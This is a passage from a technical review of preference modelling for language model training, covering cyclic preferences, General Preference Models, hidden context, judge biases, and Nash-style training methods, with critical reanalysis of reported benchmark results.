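| Instruction following, truthfulness, helpfulness | 61.6% | 100% |
| Instruction following, honesty, helpfulness | 50.0% | 100% |
| Instruction following, honesty, truthfulness | 62.9% | 100% |

Scalar rewards put answers in a single order, which can match at most two of the three preferences in a three-answer cycle, so their accuracy on such cycles can reach 67% if each pair counts equally. Three of the four Bradley–Terry results are close to this limit, though Zhang and colleagues describe the model's performance as random guessing.

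The 100% scores show that a GPM can learn a cycle in practice as well as in theory, but not how well it would learn real judges' cycles, because the labels follow a rule that the researchers imposed and contain no disagreement.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* reports a similar experiment with a fourth answer that beats the three in the cycle. That makes six pairs, three of which involve the dominant answer. Accuracy first rose from about 50% to about 75%, as the models learned to pick the dominant answer while still guessing on the other three pairs. It then rose towards 100% as they learned the cycle. HRC finished the first stage sooner than a GPM with four numbers per answer and reached a higher final accuracy. A GPM with two numbers per answer failed to learn the cycle, as expected from the geometry.

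### Results on ordinary judgements

Both teams also trained reward models from Gemma-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 80,000 ordinary comparisons, then tested them on RewardBench.

| Base model and reward model | Zhang and colleagues | *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* |
|---|---|---|
| 2B, Bradley–Terry | 74.85 | 79.76 |
| 2B, GPM with two numbers | 80.33 | 80.99 |
| 2B, GPM with four numbers | 80.43 | 80.79 |
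| 2B, GPM with six numbers | 82.29 | not tested |
| 2B, HRC with one plane | not tested | 82.20 |
| 8B, Bradley–Terry | 90.56 | 90.46 |
| 8B, GPM with two numbers | 91.37 | 91.14 |
| 8B, GPM with four numbers | 91.60 | 91.08 |
| 8B, GPM with eight numbers | 91.90 | not tested |
| 8B, HRC with two planes | not tested | 91.99 |

Zhang and colleagues report gains of 7.44 points for the smaller model and 1.34 for the larger. Much of the 7.44-point gain depends on a weak baseline. When the second team trained the smaller Bradley–Terry model, it scored nearly five points higher than Zhang and colleagues' baseline, and the two-number GPM's lead shrank from 5.5 points to 1.2.

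One possible reason is a setting that multiplies the scores by ten during training. Zhang and colleagues tuned it for GPM, while the second team applied it to every model, including Bradley–Terry.

The headline figures also come from the best of four list lengths, which Zhang and colleagues compared on the benchmark itself. They tried 16 versions of the larger GPM, varying the list length and whether the model used the prompt-dependent λ and the fixed arrow length. The versions scored between 90.18 and 91.90, and three did worse than the Bradley–Terry model.

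*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* mainly uses RewardBench 2, a harder benchmark with four answers to choose from. The benchmark's Ties section has prompts with several acceptable answers, and tests whether a model can separate these from wrong answers without strongly preferring one acceptable answer to another. The overall benchmark score is the average of six sections.

| Reward model | 2B average | 2B Ties | 8B average | 8B Ties |
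|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.93 | 37.25 | 70.10 | 73.53 |
| GPM with two numbers | 55.32 | 38.24 | 70.08 | 71.57 |
| GPM with four numbers | 56.40 | 37.25 | 69.69 | 73.53 |
| HRC with one plane | 57.63 | 39.22 | 70.95 | 74.51 |
| HRC with two planes | 57.12 | 39.22 | 70.67 | 74.51 |

HRC has the highest average for both base models, but it leads the best alternative by only 1.23 and 0.85 points. We can estimate roughly how many items each section has from the steps between its scores, which gives a sampling error of about 1.3 points for each average. The error in the difference between two models is probably smaller than it would be on separate tests, because both models answer the same questions. Even so, one training run of each model isn't enough to establish a lead this small.

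The paper presents the results on Ties as evidence that HRC handles complex preferences better. The Ties scores move in steps of 0.98 points, which suggests that Ties has 102 items. If so, HRC leads the Bradley–Terry model by one item with the larger model and two with the smaller one.

HRC was also tested with parts removed one at a time. The smaller model with one plane lost 1.14 points without the prompt-dependent λ. The larger model with two planes gained 0.37 points without it and 0.58 points without the fixed arrow length.

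### Why cycles can't explain the benchmark gains

Each RewardBench task is a single pair, which can't break Xing's loop condition, so a scalar reward model could in principle score 100%.

The same is true of RewardBench 2. If one of the four answers is right, a reward of 1 for that answer and 0 for the others fits perfectly. The Ties section is no harder to represent, because acceptable answers can share the same reward. Unlike ties, answers that judges can't rank, such as A and B, are hard to represent with scalar rewards.

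So if GPM and HRC do better on these benchmarks, they must be better at predicting judgements about new prompts and answers. That is useful, but their ability to represent cycles doesn't directly explain it. The training comparisons might contain cyclic patterns that make a scalar reward model less accurate, but there are also simpler explanations.

Because λ depends on the prompt, a model with several planes can vary the weight it gives each quality from prompt to prompt. A scalar reward model also reads the prompt, so it can learn to do this too, but it may need more data.

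The form of the score also changes how a model learns from each label. In a Bradley–Terry model, the loser affects the change in the winner's reward only through how surprising the result was. In a GPM, the loser's arrow also affects the direction in which the winner's arrow moves. The fixed arrow length may also help by limiting how far apart two answers' scores can grow, much like the penalties developers use against overfitting.

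A fairer comparison would include a model that gives each answer several numbers but can't represent cycles, such as one that passes those numbers through a small extra network to produce a single reward. If this model matched the GPM's accuracy with the same number of parameters and the same amount of tuning, cycles would be an unlikely source of the GPM's gain. A developer could also run the trained GPM on several real answers to each prompt and count how often it predicts a cycle.

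The most direct test needs repeated judgements of every pair among several answers, the same new labels needed to search for natural cycles. The developer would train each model on some of the pairs and have it predict the rest. After learning that A beats B and B beats C, a GPM could predict either result for A against C, while a scalar reward model could predict only that A beats C. The developer could start by asking people to judge all six pairs of UltraFeedback's four answers to each prompt.

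## How users, judges and alternatives change a comparison

A pair preference model can fit any table of preference probabilities, but its only inputs are the prompt and the two answers. A chemistry student and a seven-year-old can ask why ice floats in the same words, see the same two answers and choose differently. The model's inputs are identical in both cases, so it cannot predict both choices. At best it predicts how often each answer wins, and that rate depends on who judged, how carefully they read, which answer they saw first and what else was on the screen.

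### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the model's input, such as the user's identity or purpose. A dataset also has hidden context if it mixes labels that judges gave under different instructions.

"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" proves that Bradley–Terry training with hidden context (factors that affect the judgements but are missing from the data) ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average probability of beating each other answer. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks lower. The theorem assumes unlimited labels, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, and a model that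 can set each answer's reward independently.

This result follows from the update rule for rewards, under which training settles only when each answer's predicted wins match its actual wins. An answer with a higher reward has a higher predicted chance of beating any given opponent, so it must also have a higher average win rate.

The Borda count can rank one answer above another that most users prefer. Suppose 60% of users care only about accuracy and rank the ice answers A, B, C, while 40% care only about clarity and rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each answer wins.

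| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

A majority prefers A to each of the others, so A is the Condorcet winner. But B has a higher average win rate than A, and the closest Bradley–Terry fit gives B a reward of 0.31, A a reward of 0 and C a reward of −1.24. The model therefore predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, although A beats B 60% of the time. Without the comparisons involving C, the fit would have ranked A first.

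Users can exploit this. If the accuracy group pretended to prefer C to B, the averages would be 60% for A, 50% for C and 40% for B, and the group would get its favourite answer.

Ranking B first may still be the better outcome, because no user puts B last. Whether it is depends on how much each group minds getting the wrong answer, which the labels don't record. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help poorer students pay. Suppose including the information takes one point of benefit from each of the richer 80% and gives twenty points to each of the other 20%. The average user gains 3.2 points, but four out of five labels favor leaving the information out.

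If the poorer students gained only two points each, the average user would lose 0.4 points, but the labels would be the same. No training method that uses only the labels can tell these two situations apart. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, comparisons with hidden context can't determine how the answers rank by average benefit. They can in some special cases, such as when the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer.

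### Predicting a distribution of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose reward models that predict a distribution of rewards for each answer instead of one number. One version predicts a mean and a variance. The other, called categorical, predicts the probability of each of several fixed reward levels. To predict a comparison, the model draws a reward for each answer independently and compares the two.

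A categorical model can fit the 60/40 example exactly. It gives B a reward of 2, C a reward of 1, and A a reward of 3 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. The spread in A's rewards shows that A is the answer users disagree about. A's average reward is still arbitrary, because replacing the 3 with a 10 would not change any prediction.

The categorical version can also represent mild cycles, as when dice beat one another in a circle. If three answers have equally likely rewards of 2, 4 and 9, of 1, 6 and 8, and of 3, 5 and 7, each beats the next five times in nine, and the third beats the first equally often. With independent draws, the three chances can't all exceed about 62%, so this version can't represent the ice cycle at 67%.

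The researchers tested both versions on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which judges labelled about half the pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. A model trained on all the pairs has no information about which instruction each label followed. The researchers measured how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into harmful behaviour.

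| Training labels and model | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, scalar | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, scalar | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, scalar | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, categorical, average reward | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, categorical, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |
| Both, mean and variance, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |

The cautious versions score each answer at the 1st percentile of its distribution, so an answer that is very helpful by one standard and harmful by the other gets a low score. Most of the benefit came from this caution, since the categorical model did worse than the scalar one when it used average rewards. The researchers did not train a chatbot on these scores, so the test shows which answers the reward models score higher, not how a trained policy would behave.

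The predicted distributions can also reveal hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated the share of the variation in rewards that comes from differences between answers rather than from the spread within each answer's distribution. With the mean-and-variance model, the share was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the mixture. The categorical model gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both models gave the lowest share for the mixture, but the mean-and-variance model's value for the mixture was the same as the categorical model's value for harmlessness alone, so a developer can't infer much from a single value.

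### What judges notice

Judges who agree about what they want can still distort a reward model if they notice some differences more than others. In full, Xing's model gives the log-odds that a judge prefers one answer to another as

η + β × (true difference in value).

The multiplier β represents attention, as before. The default η is a pull toward one answer regardless of its quality, such as a preference for whichever answer comes first. Xing motivates the formula with rational inattention, an economic theory in which thinking takes effort and people limit how much they do.

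Uneven attention can do more than make the log-odds fail the loop test. It can also make the fitted rewards put the answers in the wrong order. Xing gives an example with true values of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, and no defaults. Here it is with moderate win rates:

| Pair | True difference | Attention | How often the better answer wins | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
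| A against C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B against C | 1 | 2.0 | 88% | 75% |

For every pair, most judges pick the better option, yet the fit wrongly ranks B above A, with rewards of 1.11 for B, 0.98 for A and 0 for C. This order follows the Borda count. B wins 64% of its comparisons and A wins 60%, because judges easily see that B is better than C but often miss that A is too.

The log-odds around this loop sum to 2.0, nearly as much as in the ice cycle, although the majorities form a clear order. Uneven attention can't produce a cycle of majorities by itself, because it changes the size of a true difference but not its direction. In Xing's model, a cycle of majorities also requires defaults.

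Comparisons alone can't separate attention from value. If judges split evenly between A and B, the two may be equally good. It may also be that A is far better but judges ignore the difference. Or A may be better by one point, and judges may fully attend to that difference but have a default preference of one point for B. Xing proves that for any set of rewards and any levels of attention, some set of default preferences fits the labels exactly.

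Assuming that there are no defaults helps only a little. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, any rewards in that order will fit, because attention can account for the rest. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 fit as well as 100, 1 and 0. A General Preference Model can match the log-odds exactly, but it doesn't solve the problem either, because it can't show how much of them comes from value.

Collecting more labels is also an expensive way to compensate for low attention. The minimum number needed to tell which of two answers is better grows roughly as 1/β², where β measures attention. If attention falls to a tenth, the developer needs about a hundred times as many labels, and if it falls to zero, no number is enough.

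### Tests of the attention account

Xing looked for the predicted loops in Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. After dropping ties and rarely compared pairs, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulated votes that followed a Bradley–Terry model. Chance alone would produce a share that large less than 1% of the time.

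The misfit was only 0.0034 bits per comparison, about 1/24 of the loss in the ice example, and some of that was noise. Counting ties as half wins weakened the result to p = 0.06. Xing also points out that the votes pool many prompts and voters, so disagreement between users could produce the same loops.

A larger test in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) is harder to reconcile with limited attention. If judges struggle to tell similar answers apart, votes between closely related models should be closer to even than the models' scores predict. Bakshi and colleagues analysed about 1.8 million Arena votes and found that these votes were further from even. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, although their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%.

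For two versions of one model, the log-odds were 1.37 times as large as the scores implied, so a predicted 70% chance of winning becomes 76%. The multiplier was 1.26 for different sizes of one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. A smaller set of votes from 2025 showed effects in the same direction, but each figure was less certain. The multiplier for versions fell to 1.19 when the researchers counted each tie as half a win.

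Bakshi and colleagues' explanation is that when two answers share most of their strengths and weaknesses, the few remaining differences decide the vote, whereas a choice between very different answers depends more on taste. This is why the corrected answer E beats A 95% of the time but only ties with B.

These results are compatible with Xing's formula, which allows any level of attention for each pair, but they count against the idea that similar answers get less attention. They also concern models, each with one score across many prompts, and Bakshi and colleagues only hypothesize that the results extend to reward models.

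Information besides the vote could help a developer separate a judge's attention from the value of the options. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The choices were almost useless for estimating how large the difference was. Response times were more useful, averaging 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The same difference affected some participants' choices six times as strongly as others'.

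Labelling companies could record response times cheaply, but it is unclear what they would reveal about written answers. The participants could see both bars in full, but a judge who doesn't know that trapped air is the wrong explanation might choose answer C quickly and confidently. Her response time would then look like that of someone who saw a large difference.

Some judges may not have a preference to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often make up an opinion when asked for one. It found that inconsistent answers in two datasets lean in particular directions, so they don't average out. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This doesn't show which verdict was right, because some inconsistent annotators may have good reasons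 to find the question difficult.

### Which answer comes first

The order of two answers is the simplest example of a default. When a pair model scores the answers in both orders, half the difference between the scores is due to content and half their sum is due to order. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026), the part due to order was on average 1.5 times as large as the part due to content for one evaluator trained on human preferences. After the researcher removed the effect of order, the evaluator still picked the preferred answer 64.7% of the time.

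Answer order affects some judges less. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), model judges ranked five answers at a time, and they ranked the answer in a given position first between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time. A judge with no position bias would do so 20% of the time.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the order of two answers has the most influence when they are close in quality. Xing's formula predicts this. A default of 0.5 toward the first answer raises its chance of winning from 50% to 62% when the answers are equally good, but only from 95% to 97% when the first answer is better by 3.

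Shuffling the order of the answers turns this bias into noise. Suppose one answer is better by 1 in log-odds, and judges favor whichever answer comes first, also by 1. The better answer wins 88% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, which averages to 69%, compared with 73% without the bias. Its log-odds of winning fall from 1 to 0.80, so the reward model learns a smaller difference than the true one.

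The order of the answers can't directly affect a scalar reward model, because the model scores each answer separately. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) notes that five of the nine tests in CALM, a collection of bias tests for model judges, therefore don't apply to such a model. A scalar reward model can still learn other biases from its labels, such as a preference for longer answers.

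### What else is on the menu

When judges see more than two answers, the extra ones can change the choice between the first two. The Bradley–Terry model extends to larger sets by making each answer's chance of being chosen proportional to e^r, where r is its reward. The odds between two answers then depend only on their own rewards, whatever other answers are shown. Theorists call this property Luce's choice axiom or the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

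Similar answers can break the axiom. Judges split evenly between A and B, and between E and B, so under the axiom A, B and E would each get a third of the choices. But the judges who value accuracy nearly all prefer E to A, so E and B would each get about half and A almost nothing. Adding E therefore takes choices mainly from A, which it closely resembles, rather than equally from A and B.

Research on consumers has identified two other patterns. In the attraction effect, adding an option that is clearly worse than one of the originals, but not clearly worse than the other, makes people more likely to choose the one that beats it. In the compromise effect, an option gains when a new, more extreme one makes it the middle choice. Here are two answers with invented marks out of ten, and two possible additions:

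| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Effect of adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 3 | |
| Second | 6 | 7 | |
| Decoy | 8 | 2 | Attraction favours the first answer |
| Extreme | 2 | 10 | Compromise favours the second answer |

The attraction effect can arise when a judge ranks the answers on each criterion and adds up points for their places. With only the first two answers, each has one first place and one second place, so they tie. If the decoy is added and first, second and third places earn three, two and one points, the first answer gets 3 + 2 = 5 and the second gets 1 + 3 = 4. The first answer wins because the decoy ranks between them on accuracy, which widens its lead there.

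The same judge can't show the compromise effect. With the extreme answer present, the middle answer comes second on both criteria. If accuracy has weight w and clarity has weight 1 − w, the middle answer scores 2, the first answer scores 1 + 2w and the extreme answer scores 3 − 2w. For the middle answer to win, w would have to be both below and above a half. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) proves this for a model of choice in which people attend to different criteria with different probabilities and add up the ranks.

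Language models also change their choices when the menu changes, but not always in the same direction:

- In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024), a candidate gained when researchers added a weaker one whom only that candidate beat on every qualification. A candidate who was worse than both had little effect.
- In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), adding a strictly worse third option shifted the odds between the original two in every model, slightly for Llama 3.1 8B and heavily for Gemma 4.
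- *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) tested Jev, a model that picks an option from a list, on sorting short user requests into categories. An added option that resembled the wrong category took probability from it, the opposite of the attraction effect. An exact copy of an option changed the top choice for 15% of requests.

Bakshi and colleagues ran the test closest to reward modelling, with four language models choosing among three answers. When they pooled choices over prompts, a near-copy of an answer took votes mostly from that answer. Within single prompts, the effect was smaller and clear for only two of the four models. Part of the pooled effect may therefore come from prompts that favour both similar answers or neither.

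A reward model trained on rankings may learn some of these effects. When an InstructGPT contractor ranked nine answers, the preference between any two may have depended on the other seven. The tests on language models suggest this is possible, but they don't show how large the effect is for people.

### Judging side by side and judging alone

A user normally sees one answer, with no alternatives beside it. The psychologist Christopher Hsee showed in the 1990s that people's preferences can reverse depending on whether they judge things together or alone. In one study, people priced second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for the new-looking one, while people who saw both offered more for the larger one. Hsee argued that a torn cover is obviously bad, but it is hard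 to know whether 10,000 entries is a lot without something to compare it with.

*Peering Through Preferences* found many disagreements of this kind between scores for answers shown alone and in pairs. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* tested how easily model judges could be misled under each method. The researchers rewrote rejected answers to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judges then switched to them in about 35% of cases when comparing answers in pairs, but in only 9% when scoring each one separately.

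In a second test, the researchers wrote answers that followed their formatting instructions equally well and differed only in these features. Judges gave the answers identical scores 85–93% of the time when scoring them separately, but called a tie only 2–7% of the time when comparing them side by side, although the instructions allowed ties. Side-by-side comparison therefore led judges to prefer one answer because of irrelevant differences.

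Seeing two answers together also brings out differences that matter. *MENLO* (2025) tested how well models judge which answers sound more natural in 47 languages. Models chose the better answer up to 18 percentage points more accurately when they saw both than when they scored each one alone with a detailed rubric.

Separate scores and side-by-side comparisons may hardly agree on individual answers. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) found correlations of only 0.14 and 0.10 between the separate and side-by-side verdicts of two models that judged recorded speech. When the researchers added silence to recordings, one judge gave the padded and original versions the same score 84–86% of the time but preferred the padded version in only 7% of direct comparisons.

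The answer that a response is compared with can affect the result as much as the choice of judge. Some benchmarks compare every model's answers with those of one fixed model, called an anchor. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) reports that correlation with human judgements differed by 0.18 to 0.31 between the best and worst anchors, depending on the judge. This was comparable to the effect of changing the judge, and often larger.

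Neither method is always closer to what helps a user who sees only one answer. A side-by-side comparison can mislead by favoring a slightly more confident tone that makes no difference to her. But it can also reveal a mistake that matters to her, such as C's error about trapped air, which she won't notice if she has no other answer to compare it with.

### Stating the user, the purpose and the standard

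A developer can remove some hidden context by stating the reader and purpose in the prompt and recording whether each judge assessed helpfulness or harmlessness.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences shouldn't be the final target of training, because people construct them from reasons and values. They think an AI system should instead follow standards that suit its role, such as those of a good general-purpose assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. They also criticise current practice for mixing judgements about whether an answer meets a particular norm with judgements about which answer someone prefers overall.

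For the ice question, the standard for a children's tutor might require a correct explanation that a child can follow. A would fail because it is too dense and C because it is wrong, however many judges liked them. B would also fail until someone corrected its figure. Unlike a comparison, the standard shows that none of the three is good enough.

A written standard doesn't solve some of the earlier problems. A judge who misses the error in C will miss it whatever the instructions, and she may still favour the answer she reads first. People will also disagree about the standards, so they will still have to combine conflicting preferences when they negotiate. That may be easier than handling conflict over individual answers, because people can openly debate a short list of rules. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their arguments as a research agenda and say the arguments aren't decisive.

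Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that choosing between two answers is much less demanding than writing an ideal one, and that training on such choices has been surprisingly effective at making models helpful. They expect this training to remain a key part of model development even if it isn't the best method. InstructGPT's improvement over GPT-3 supports their view.

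Reward models can predict people's preferences less well when a prompt has several correct answers. In one experiment, three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each answer in 150 pairs. A widely used reward model's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with these estimates when the prompt had one correct answer, but 0.57 when it had several. For example, the model was 85% confident that people would prefer "fall" to "summer" as the best season.

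Padmakumar and colleagues then had a language model judge each training pair ten times, and trained the reward model to leave a larger gap between the two answers' scores when the ten judgements agreed. The correlation rose to 0.63 for prompts with several correct answers and stayed at 0.80 for the others. This method takes little extra work, but it relies on a language model's ten judgements to reflect how much a population would disagree.

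Comparisons and standards can also be combined, because a judge can compare two answers by a written standard as easily as by her own taste. To measure the benefit, a developer could have the same judges compare the same answers twice, some weeks apart. The judges would first be asked to pick the more helpful answer, and the second time they would also be given the reader, purpose and standard. If hidden context had caused the disagreement, judges would agree more often the second time, and the log-odds around each loop of comparisons would sum closer to zero.

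## Training a language model when preferences form cycles

Better instructions may remove some cycles from judges' preferences, but probably not all of them, and the language model still has to answer the questions where cycles remain. If judges prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A, there is no best answer for the model to learn, so the developer needs another rule for deciding how often the model should give each one.

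When preferences form a cycle, the answer favoured by training on a scalar reward depends on how often judges happen to compare each pair. If they rarely compare A with C, the closest Bradley–Terry fit to the ice cycle gives rewards of 0.52 for A, 0 for B and −0.52 for C. If the starting policy writes the three answers equally often and the penalty for moving away from it is λ = 1, the trained policy writes A 51% of the time, B 31% and C 18%. With λ = 0.1, it writes A more than 99% of the time, although two-thirds of judges prefer C to A. If judges compare all three pairs equally often, the rewards are equal and the policy doesn't change.

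### Beating an opponent

Instead of asking how much reward an answer earns, a developer can ask how often it beats another policy's answers. Nash learning from human feedback, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, turns this question into a game. As Liu and colleagues set it out, two policies get the same prompt and each writes an answer. A pair preference model gives the probability that a judge prefers one answer to the other. The chance that policy π beats policy π′ is the average over the answers they might write:

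P(π beats π′) = Σ π(y) π′(y′) P(y beats y′)

One policy tries to raise this number and the other tries to lower it. The developer wants the policy with the best result against its most dangerous opponent:

max over π of [min over π′ of P(π beats π′)]

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither can do better by changing while the other stays the same. In practice, training also penalizes both policies for moving away from the starting policy, but we can ignore that penalty for now.

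In the ice example, each answer beats the next two times in three. An answer meets an identical copy half a win at a time, so the chances of winning are:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 67% | 33% | 50% |
| B | 33% | 50% | 67% | 50% |
| C | 67% | 33% | 50% | 50% |

No single answer can be the solution. If one policy always writes A, the other should always write C. The first should then switch to B, the second to A, and so on. But if one policy writes each answer a third of the time, every answer wins half the time against it, so the other policy can't gain by changing. Against any other mixture, some answer wins more than half the time. For example, always writing C wins 53% of the time against a policy that writes A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%.

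The shares are equal only because the three win rates are equal. In any cycle of three, each answer's share is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. If C beat A nine times in ten instead of two in three, B's share would rise to about 55%, and A and C would get about 23% each. B gains because C is now a stronger answer, and B beats C.

If we add an answer D that judges prefer to each of the other three 90% of the time, the solution is to write D every time, and the cycle among the other three no longer matters. A policy that always writes D wins at least half the time against any opponent, and a policy that sometimes writes another answer loses to it more often than it wins.

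### When the solution mixes answers

Liu and colleagues prove that, when there are no exact ties, the game has a solution in which the model always writes the same answer if and only if there is a Condorcet winner, and that this solution is then the only one. Without a Condorcet winner, the solution must mix at least three answers, because with only two, one would beat the other and the model would have no reason to write the loser.

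The solution uses only answers from the smallest group whose members all beat every answer outside it, but it can leave out some answers in that group. Suppose a fourth answer, F, beats A two times in three but loses to B and to C two times in three. All four answers are in the group because they form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, C beats F and F beats A. But F wins only 44% of the time against the equal mixture of A, B and C, so the solution gives F zero probability.

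When the penalty is very weak, a policy trained on a scalar reward writes whichever answer has the highest reward, whether or not a majority prefers it to the others. In the ice example, 60% of users rank the answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A is the Condorcet winner, but the Bradley–Terry fit gives B the highest reward, so the scalar reward trains the policy to write B, while the game trains it to write A. Liu and colleagues use the same pattern of preferences, with five labelers, to show that scalar training can miss a Condorcet winner.

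They also argue that Nash learning is better at preserving minority preferences, because under their assumptions a Condorcet winner becomes unlikely as the number of answers grows, and without one the solution is a mixture of answers. But when there is a Condorcet winner, the solution is to give that answer every time, so minority preferences are not reflected in the output at all. This happens in one of their own examples, where an answer beats the other three only 53%, 52% and 51% of the time. In the 60/40 example, the game's solution is the answer that 40% of users like least, while the answer with the highest scalar reward is the one that nobody puts last.

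A mixture also doesn't necessarily leave users better off on average. Suppose the three single-minded judges are the users, and each gets three points for her favourite answer, two for the next and one for the last. Each of the ice answers earns six points in total, so every mixture gives an average of two points per user. The equal mixture shares good and bad answers more evenly over many questions. If the policy knew which user was asking, it could give each her favourite, for an average of three points.

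### A score that depends on the opponent

A language model can write too many answers for the whole game to be solved directly. Practical methods fix the opponent for a while and train the policy against it. An answer's average margin against that fixed opponent is a single number, like a reward.

Here are the average log-odds in the ice example against three different opponents:

| Opponent writes | A | B | C | Order |
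|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% A, 30% B, 20% C | 0.07 | −0.21 | 0.14 | C, A, B |
| 20% A, 50% B, 30% C | 0.14 | 0.07 | −0.21 | A, B, C |
| Each a third of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 | Three-way tie |

Each row gives a valid ranking, but only against that row's opponent. A developer who trained the policy on the first row and never updated the scores would be training on a scalar reward that favoured C.

The arrows in the General Preference Model make these averages easy to calculate, because an answer's average score against a policy equals its score against the average of that policy's arrows. In the third row, the three arrows cancel, so the opponent's average arrow has zero length and every answer scores zero against it.

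If the preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model, changing the opponent doesn't change how the answers rank. An answer's average log-odds of winning are then its own reward minus the opponent's average reward, and that average is the same for every answer to a prompt.

### General Preference Optimization

Zhang and colleagues built a training method on this idea, called General Preference Optimization, or GPO. Each round works as follows:

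1. Sample several answers to each prompt from the current policy, which also serves as the opponent.
2. Score each answer by its average log-odds of beating the sampled answers.
3. Train the policy to make each answer more or less likely according to its score.
4. Use the new policy as the opponent in the next round.

Ideally, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(s/β), where s is the answer's score and β controls how far the policy moves.

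GPO resembles an earlier method, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), which uses an answer's average win rate instead of its log-odds. Raising a win rate from 90% to 99% adds 0.09 to an SPPO score but raises the log-odds from 2.20 to 4.60, so GPO gives more credit for decisive wins. A Condorcet winner is the solution under either score, but without one, the mixtures can differ. In the cycle where C beats A nine times in ten, B's share is 55% with win rates and 61% with log-odds.

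Zhang and colleagues prove that the average of the policies from all rounds approaches the solution, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds. The proof assumes that scores are bounded, that β grows with the planned number of rounds, and that each round of training is solved exactly.

The guarantee doesn't cover the last policy, which can move away from the solution in a pure cycle. In the ice example, the scores of A, B and C against any opponent add up to zero, so multiplying the shares by e^(s/β) doesn't change their product. Unless the shares were already equal, the new ones add up to more than 1, and scaling them back to a total of 1 reduces the product. The product is largest when the shares are equal, so each exact update moves the policy further from the equal mixture. The policy circles the solution, while the average of the policies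 converges.

Zhang and colleagues ran three rounds and tested the policy from each round rather than the average. With so few rounds, we can infer little from the theorem about how close they got to a solution.

### What the General Preference Model changed in practice

The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with rewards from either a Bradley–Terry model or a General Preference Model, using both SPPO and GPO. They tested the policies on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 general prompts. GPT-4-turbo judged each answer against one it had written itself. The benchmark reports a raw win rate and a length-controlled one, which corrects for the judge's tendency to favour longer answers.

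These are the results after three rounds, with the Bradley–Terry figure first in each cell:

| Reward model and training | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Increase in length with GPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, SPPO | 42.1% → 45.6% | 40.0% → 36.1% | 17% |
| 2B, GPO | 44.2% → 48.3% | 42.2% → 37.7% | 20% |
| 8B, SPPO | 40.9% → 41.6% | 42.6% → 39.5% | 22% |
| 8B, GPO | 38.6% → 41.5% | 40.4% → 39.0% | 65% |

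The starting policy had a length-controlled win rate of 23.1%, so every version improved a lot. But the General Preference Model's advantage over Bradley–Terry rewards appears only in the raw win rates. Policies trained with it had higher length-controlled rates in two of the four settings after the first round, and lower rates in all four after the second and third.

Longer answers therefore probably account for much of the raw gains. Zhang and colleagues base their claim of improvement on the raw win rates. They also say that GPO consistently outperforms SPPO, but with the 8B reward models, GPO had lower raw win rates than SPPO after the third round.

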